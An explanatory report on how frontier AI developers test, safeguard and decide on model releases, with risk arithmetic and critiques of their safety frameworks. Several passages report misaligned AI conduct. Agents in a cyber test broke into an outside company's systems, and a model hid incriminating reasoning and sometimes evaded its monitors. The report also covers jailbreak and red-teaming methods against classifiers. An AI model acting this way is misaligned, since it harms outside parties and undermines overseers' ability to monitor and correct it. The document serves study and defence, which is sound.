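# Safety safeguards in frontier AI release decisions, and whether they last under competition

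## How a frontier model is released and what counts as a safeguard

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that build them. Many of the capabilities that make such a model useful also make it dangerous. For example, a model that can find flaws in a customer's own software can also find them in someone else's. Before a release, the developer therefore tests how much the model could help someone cause serious harm and adds safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm without lowering the model's underlying capability. The developer's published policy, called a safety framework, specifies which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. The developer reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model.

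Companies do much of this by choice. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework as voluntary, and OpenAI (2026) covers its duties under Californian and European law in a separate document.

### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI described most of the stages of its release as they happened. It was also the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, the higher of its two capability thresholds. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the lower threshold, High, as ability that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical as ability that opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds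 of billions of dollars in damage.

The first stage is training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data and then, in reinforcement learning, attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Customers cannot use an unfinished model, but it can already do damage if it has tools and a network connection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold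 until 28 August.

The capability tests overlapped with all this. To find out what a determined misuser could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, since better techniques may later draw out more. One of Astra's tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra got full marks. OpenAI distrusted the score because old flaws may have appeared in the training data, and in one task Astra had recalled a different flaw and used that. The company then built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that expert-led trials against a well-protected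 browser and operating system also produced working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, often begins before anyone outside has access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developer intends, before staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent, a model that carries out programming work by itself. OpenAI paused any work that did not yet meet the new controls.

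The last two stages, restricted release to a selected group and general release to any customer, happened at the same time. OpenAI began the general release on 3 September with full cyber safeguards in place, while a small group of testers got access for advanced security work. Vetted defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw really is open to attack), Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks in its ordinary configuration and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks like those security teams commission on their own systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. Saying that OpenAI "released Astra" is therefore incomplete without specifying which configuration it released and who got access.

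### Who decides

At OpenAI, a panel of the company's own leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are enough. The group makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership, which the company defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without them; OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For Astra's launch, the group made its recommendation, and leadership then found the safeguards sufficient.

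During training and internal use, the first decision may fall to whoever is on call. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its highest alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In its posts, OpenAI does not name the person or committee that decided on the longer pause in August.

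Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. Every three to six months, the company also publishes a risk report in which it argues how much risk its models pose overall and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether that assessment is adequate and whether to approve any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the board, are normally told of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is required when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

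Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needs an outsider's consent to release a model. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them. Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Its Trust can also ask for a full review at other times.

### What each kind of safeguard acts on

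Trained refusals act on the model's own behaviour. The developer trains the model to turn down dangerous requests, including those in which a user tries to trick it into complying, an attempt known as a jailbreak. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The dangerous ability is still there, which is why testers can measure it on a version without the refusals. (Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. That lowers the capability itself, so it is a different sort of measure.)

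A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. In Astra's case, a fast classifier first picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model then examines those and blocks anything in a forbidden category. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds detectors that read Astra's internal activity while it writes an answer and can hold the answer back until a second check clears it. OpenAI says it trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers so that the two will tend to fail on different requests. If each of two layers misses one dangerous request in a hundred, one in ten thousand gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in a hundred does when they miss the same requests.

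Account checks and access tiers limit access to a model according to who is using it. A developer may verify a customer's identity, ban accounts that break the rules, or open a stronger version to people it trusts. It can also add restrictions, as OpenAI does by giving accounts it rates as higher risk a version of Astra that refuses a wider range of security work. In its October 2024 plans for tiered access, Anthropic (2026) proposed to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work, and to count the vetting as compensation for relaxing other safeguards. These protections depend on the quality of the vetting, and they can fail if someone steals a trusted customer's account.

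Agents need another kind of monitoring because the harm may come from their actions rather than from what they tell a user. OpenAI's monitors for Astra check the agent's actions together with its chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces as it works. They look for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a session. Because they run alongside the agent, harm can occur before they intervene, and they cannot automatically stop work done through some of OpenAI's developer interfaces. OpenAI reports a further weakness. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating material in its chain of thought, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than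 its predecessor.

All of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping sole control of the weights, the numbers produced by training that are in effect the model. A thief with a copy could run the model with no classifier, account check or monitor, and could retrain it to stop refusing requests. OpenAI encrypts Astra's weights and restricts who can reach them. Anthropic's 2024 plans included requiring more than one person to approve access, making permissions expire, and using decoy weights to expose intruders.

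### Three ways to count the risk

Suppose a town's only pharmacy sells a strong painkiller. If the pills stood on an open shelf, 100 people a year would be poisoned. This is the pre-safeguard risk. Prescriptions and childproof caps reduce the number to 5, which is the residual risk that remains with safeguards in place. Then a second shop opens and sells the same pills to anyone. The town now has about 100 poisonings a year whatever the pharmacist does. Her sales add perhaps 1 to the total, and would add perhaps 3 if she gave up her checks. Marginal risk is the harm a seller adds to what would happen anyway. When these terms are applied to a frontier model, the second shop corresponds to a rival's model.

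The example also shows that the measures can differ widely. Marginal risk can be tiny even when a town has many poisonings, and the pharmacist's checks, which once prevented 95 poisonings, now prevent 2. Both companies' policies account for this. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other developers' models when it judges a release. Anthropic commits to assessing the risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

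### If-then commitments and where they came from

The frameworks developed around if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a capability threshold, either named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. OpenAI's rule for biology is typical. If a model can give a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical weapon, OpenAI must have misuse safeguards that meet its High standard in place before deploying the model externally. Such commitments are attractive because nobody has to agree in advance on when the danger will arrive, and a developer takes on the burden of a safeguard only once a model needs it.

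An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the same form. A model past the threshold needed a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If Anthropic could not provide them at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until it could. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

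Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies, including all three developers (Google on behalf of DeepMind), agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks and set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds, and the commitments were not legally binding.

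| Framework | First published | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 (revision announced August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Version 3, September 2025, possibly revised since |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | Original text |

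The developers revise these documents often and on their own authority. Anthropic's policy has been through nine versions, five of them in 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. When Astra reached it, OpenAI described the new safeguards in blog posts and in the system card, and said that the framework would change. The entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new edition.

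One remaining question is whether safeguards do what developers claim. OpenAI concluded that Astra was safe enough to release with refusals, classifiers, access tiers and monitors all in place, and a reader of the system card may fairly ask which of them the conclusion depends on. A safeguard is decisive if the developer's own conclusion about risk would change without it. The other question is whether safeguards last. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival that doesn't monitor saves that computing power, and a company can change a promise it wrote itself.

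## The case that safeguards make release acceptable

In an inability argument, a developer defends the release of a powerful model by claiming that it could not give serious help to someone planning mass harm. In a safeguards argument, the developer concedes that the model might, but claims that refusals, classifiers, access checks and monitoring will stop nearly everyone who tries to get that help. Anthropic used both arguments in a single announcement in May 2025, when it released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, its baseline set of protections, and the more capable Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. In tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ability, Sonnet 4 improved modestly on its predecessor and did not come close to the level that called for stronger protection. Opus 4 did much better, and Anthropic could no longer be sure that it was below that level.

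### Why developers changed their argument

An inability argument applies to every user, however skilled, and still holds if someone steals the weights, because the model has no dangerous ability to unlock. Customers also face few restrictions, since the developer has little reason to block anyone. A safeguards argument holds only while the safeguards work and the weights have not been stolen. Developers came to rely on it despite these limits because their tests stopped supporting an inability argument.

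Those tests are stand-ins for a task that nobody can ethically run in full. When a model does badly on virology questions and planning exercises, its developer can be fairly confident that it would be little help with the real task. Good results are harder to interpret, because a model may know the answers and still be unable to guide an amateur through months of failure-prone laboratory work. High scores therefore remove evidence that a model lacks the ability without proving that it has it, and Anthropic found that settling the question takes longer as models near its thresholds. As Anthropic described it, its policy at the time required stronger protections even for a model that it had not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold.

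Developers also point to the benefits of release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it expects some of the most transformative benefits of AI to come from science, engineering and research, including from the same biological and cyber abilities that it tracks as dangerous. A company that held back every such model would deny it to vaccine researchers and network defenders as well as attackers. Safeguards let the developer separate these groups, at least roughly. If the separation is good enough, the public gets most of the benefit and little of the danger.

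### What remains after the safeguards

Residual risk from misuse is a sum over groups of attackers. For each group, multiply the number of attempts (N) by the share that gets past the safeguard (s), by the chance that such an attempt then succeeds (p), and by the harm that a success would do (H):

R = Σ (N × s × p × H)

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model adds almost nothing to p for any group. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts a larger p and claims that s is small. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an imaginary developer. It models how often users attempt misuse and how likely they are to succeed, then argues that the total stays below a set threshold.

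Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and every success would do the same harm. Ten of them are skilled, and the rest are casual attackers with little chance of success.

| Group | Attempts | Chance of success if not blocked | Share blocked | Expected successes, no safeguard | Expected successes, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 990 | 0.1% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Skilled | 10 | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
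| All | 1,000 | | 98.5% | 1.99 | 0.51 |

The safeguard blocks 98.5 per cent of attempts but reduces expected successes by only about 74 per cent. Almost all the remaining expected successes come from the ten skilled attackers. Improving the block rate for casual attackers from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change the total. Blocking 75 per cent of skilled attackers instead of 50 would cut it by about half, to 0.26, though the overall block rate would rise only from 98.5 to 98.8 per cent. If a skilled attacker's success did ten times as much harm as a casual one's, the original safeguard would cut expected harm by only 54 per cent.

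The safeguard is still useful. A developer can fairly say that it prevents three-quarters of the misuse attempts that would otherwise be expected to succeed, with only modest inconvenience to honest customers. Whether the remaining quarter is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful attempt would do, which block rates don't measure.

The figures also don't account for the number of answers an attacker would need, which favours the defender. Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that AI could contribute to CBRN risk mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. One leaked answer would then be of little use. If a project needs twenty separate answers, the classifier blocks each request half the time, and a blocked user can't try again, the chance of getting all twenty is about one in a million. In practice people do try again, which is why developers add account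 bans and monitoring to the classifier.

A universal jailbreak, a prompting method that works on nearly any question, removes this advantage. In its report on its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, Anthropic describes the worst category as techniques that draw out detailed and accurate information for most questions in a field "despite the safeguards in place". Attackers can also share such a method. If one made the 990 casual attackers in the example as hard to block as the skilled group, expected successes would nearly double, from 0.51 to about 1. If it defeated the safeguard altogether, the total would return to 1.99.

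*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* simulates what would happen if a jailbreak leaked and the assistant went back to behaving as it did before the developer added any protection. The simulation assumes that the leak does not change how often people attempt misuse. That looks optimistic, because a working public method would probably attract some people who had not bothered to try before.

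### How developers test misuse safeguards

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the most fully documented case. The "constitution" is a written list of prohibited uses of a model, clearly permitted uses, and uses that may be legitimate but touch on a dangerous subject. A language model writes many sample requests and answers for each category, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a prototype with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They offered the red-teamers up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found one that got answers to most of the questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. To count, an answer had to cover enough of the points on that question's rubric, in enough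 technical depth, so vague or garbled text would fail.

That prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. A revised version did better on both. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4 per cent against the guarded one. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing power needed to run the model rose by 23.7 per cent.

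A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needs less computation. Like OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, it monitors the model's internal activity and runs the more computationally demanding check only on conversations that look suspicious. Its classifiers also assess each answer together with the request that led to it. The system refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Some of the red-teamers came from outside the company, through the bounty platform HackerOne, the British and American government AI institutes (UK AISI and US CAISI) and the research group FAR.AI.

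Red-teaming that finds no flaw gives only an upper limit on how easy flaws are to find. If testers find nothing in 3,000 hours, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate at no more than about one discovery per 1,000 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. That assumes the testers are as good as real attackers and that discoveries come at a steady rate. If a product has millions of users, attackers could spend 1,000 hours looking for flaws fairly quickly.

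Testing therefore has to continue after launch, and a bug bounty is one way to do it. Anthropic pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, which gives them a reason not to sell or publish what they find. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the bounty and other red-teaming had uncovered a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that the company had found remedies for them. Some jailbreaks also make the model noticeably worse at its work. This lowers p in the formula for attackers who use them, so bypassing the safeguards does not always lead to a successful attack.

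The harm a jailbreak can do depends on how quickly the developer responds. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on the severity. It has a language model write many variations on the attack and trains a classifier on the results. Anthropic found in its research that this works well against similar attacks and less well against dissimilar ones. If the 1,000 attempts were spread evenly over a year, a jailbreak that defeated the safeguard completely for two weeks would add about 0.06 expected successes, and one that lasted six months would add about 0.74. The two-week figure may be too high, because most weapons projects would take longer than that. But a developer can only fix a jailbreak within two weeks if it learns of it, so Anthropic also pays firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

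Safeguards also cause false refusals, and the average rate across all traffic understates the problem for biologists, who ask about viruses far more often than most users. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but it continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

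Outsiders have begun to track the same problem after release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs BioTIER, a test of 542 prompts that specialists with doctorates wrote and sorted into three tiers. SecureBio thinks the most dangerous topics should stay restricted, risky but useful ones should be open to verified researchers, and ordinary biology should be open to everyone. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) covers models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores were stable, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts to 57 per cent in early November. These prompts include questions close to the dangerous boundary, so the scores are not comparable with a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on general traffic. They do suggest that the same safeguard can affect specialists and ordinary customers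 very differently, and that a launch-day score can go out of date within weeks.

### The first activations

Before Opus 4, Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 because it judged the model far enough below the CBRN threshold. A model would reach that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, though, and expected a coming model to approach the threshold. It decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model whether or not they proved necessary, so that they would be ready in advance and it could start finding their faults.

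The results for Opus 4 were as expected. Anthropic's *System card* for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covered trials of how much the models helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, and tests of evading DNA suppliers' screening. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 on virus acquisition, behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts, and used tools better. Some outside testers said its performance differed in kind from that of any model they had tried before. Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

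The new protections covered deployment and security. During deployment, constitutional classifiers checked requests and answers in real time, initially for biological weapons only. Slower monitors examined conversations afterwards. They were more accurate because they had more time and computing power, and they showed how often the live classifiers had missed something. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions from some of the blocks. For security, Anthropic aimed to protect the weights from most attackers other than states. One measure limited how fast data could leave its network, which gives the company time to notice a theft because the weights are a very large file.

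Anthropic wrote that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect", and it kept the right to go back to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need the extra protection. It also stated that Opus 4 did not require the next level up, ASL-4. Anthropic had therefore given up the inability argument at the ASL-3 threshold but still relied on it at ASL-4.

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for the user. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires misuse safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included refusal training for dual-use requests, always-on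 classifiers and reasoning monitors, and action against offending accounts.

Both companies acted before they had proof of danger, which is much of what critics of the industry had asked of them. Uncertainty about danger normally favours the party that wants to carry on, but here it led both companies to switch on protections. The drawback of acting early is that a developer may add safeguards without settling the capability question. In the formula, it has then lowered s without knowing p, the pre-safeguard risk, so it cannot say how much risk its safeguards are holding back.

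### Claude Opus 5.5

By September 2026 Anthropic was more definite. It now uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

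The CB-2 finding relies on a comparison. Three weeks earlier Anthropic had released one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that pair placed the model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. The company's reasoning is that expert talent is the bottleneck for a novel weapon, and a model that cannot replace the expert leaves the bottleneck in place. (The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that an earlier rewording had made CB-2 harder to reach.)

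| Release | Anthropic's finding on biological and chemical weapons | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Well short of the CBRN threshold | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the threshold | ASL-3 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Expanded for Fable 5, lifted for Mythos 5's trusted partners |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | ASL-3 protections, as on Claude Opus 4.8 |
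| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Expanded, as on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |

The threshold finding alone does not determine the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reached the same conclusion about the two thresholds as the one for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5, the later and stronger model, got wider protections. The part of the case that rests on what the models cannot do is also weaker than it was. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers with ample resources. Safeguards built to stop amateurs are likely to work worst against these attackers, who are few but more likely to succeed and could do much more harm. If Anthropic is wrong about CB-2, evidence that its classifiers protect against CB-1 misuse would not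 be enough to make the case for release.

Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test that Anthropic reported, though the company saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic responded by temporarily widening its safety margin, so its classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. In agent tests without the extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, so those safeguards matter more for it than for earlier models.

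*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, an older model, so most blocked cyber requests do not end in a refusal. A false alarm therefore does much less harm, since an honest programmer gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. An attacker also gets the weaker answer, so the residual-risk sum must still include the chance that a rerouted attempt succeeds with Opus 4.8. Verified security professionals and biology researchers can apply for wider access.

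Outside evidence came from the evaluation organisation METR (2026), which spent ten business days testing whether Opus 5.5 could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The tests did not concern the misuse safeguards, and METR did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic described the findings as consistent with its own judgement that the model could not replace its researchers. METR was not paid, and it wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

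### Safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace it to safety-critical industries. It is meant to explain why a system's test results make it safe enough to release, which a system card can leave unexplained even after hundreds of pages of results. For misuse, the developer would start from a red team's results, estimate how many attackers would get past the safeguards and what they could then do, and compare the resulting total with a limit it had set in advance. Someone who doubts the conclusion can then look for the step that fails.

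Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument of roughly this form about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic breaks the argument into numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (an inability argument), that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated. The claims differ in strength. For instance, Anthropic calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" where the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger covert capabilities than it has measured.

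OpenAI has proposed making this kind of argument earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Hugging Face break-in that July had shown that safeguards that start only at release come too late. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unforeseen behaviour.

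The proposed documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would fix training tasks that reward cheating and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. OpenAI would also hide the model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score its work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it is doing, and monitors that read the reasoning would then be of little use.

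*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's account for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes a "dissent report", in which someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. A newly discovered flaw that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to pause every affected run. The safety case must therefore remain valid throughout training, not only when the run is approved.

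The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release to outside customers. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sealed environments without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. Once a model has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

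OpenAI has since suggested that the whole industry work this way. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes a proposal from chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman that developers show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a defined capability threshold. For the first threshold, the evidence would mainly concern whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI has found this monitoring harder as its models improve.

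## The case that release rests on judgement more than on safeguards

Many sceptics accept that classifiers and access checks work about as well as developers report. They object to how developers go from those results to a release. They point out that people inside the company decide whether a model has reached the threshold, whether the protections are good enough, and whether to go ahead anyway, even though an if-then commitment looks like a rule. In their view, the company uses the framework's terms to describe a decision that the framework's text did not settle.

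The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two gaps that leave room for judgement in release decisions. AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders have also done little to check whether companies comply with them, partly because no standard external audit exists.

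### Wording that leaves room

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, assessed the wording of the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the decisions. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it ignores, 25 per cent on one it partly addresses, and 100 per cent on one where it meets the highest standard.

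No company scored well. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best provision among its peers for every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

These totals don't settle the argument. The grading used an aspirational standard and covered only what companies had written down, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. By design, "may" also earned lower marks than "will", so the totals partly incorporate the sceptics' complaint. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy rather than the 2026 rewrite.

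Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they make go/no-go decisions, with Anthropic and OpenAI scoring 75 per cent. No company scored above 22 per cent for stating how much risk it will accept, or above 10 per cent for setting a measurable standard for its deployment safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. A reader can therefore learn much more about who makes the decision than about which results would require them to stop a release.

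OpenAI's framework makes its leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". It sets no maximum probability of severe harm that leadership may accept. Clauses about pausing are even looser. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is firmer, but does not cover withdrawing a model already in use. Several companies also measure their risk against what rivals do.

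The study concludes that companies specify security measures, such as protection of the weights, more precisely than deployment safeguards, such as classifiers. It cites scores of 74 per cent for security measures and 40 per cent for deployment safeguards. Each is the best score that any single company achieved, not an average or the share of measures that companies have specified. Each combines how precisely the company defines its measures (60 per cent of the score) with its proof that they are sufficient (40 per cent). Amazon earned the 74 with 90 for precision and 50 for proof. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the 40, with 50 for precision and 25 for proof. The medians below come from the study's individual scores.

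| | Security measures | Deployment safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 74% | 40% |
| Median of the twelve | 27.5% | 25% |
| Best score for precision alone | 90% | 50% |
| Median for precision alone | 37.5% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 40% |

The gap of 34 points comes mostly from Amazon, which wrote nearly three pages about its security infrastructure. The typical company has a small gap, Anthropic and OpenAI have none, and Google DeepMind's is reversed. Better evidence for the sceptics' case is that no company scored above 25 per cent for showing in its framework that its deployment safeguards would be enough.

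Developers defend loose wording as a way to keep their risk assessments accurate. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, whom Stelling and colleagues cite, argues that overly rigid commitments can distort these assessments. If a finding automatically stops a release, staff come under pressure to report a different one, and the company may end up with neither an accurate assessment nor a pause. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording suits a company that is still learning how to manage these risks. But such wording makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments, which developers invite them to do when they cite their frameworks in support of a release.

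### Tests that end in "cannot rule out"

Even with firmer wording, someone would still have to judge the facts. One of the two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is for a model with tools to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". The threshold doesn't specify a test score that a model must reach. When OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold, it described a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly looser than "without human intervention".

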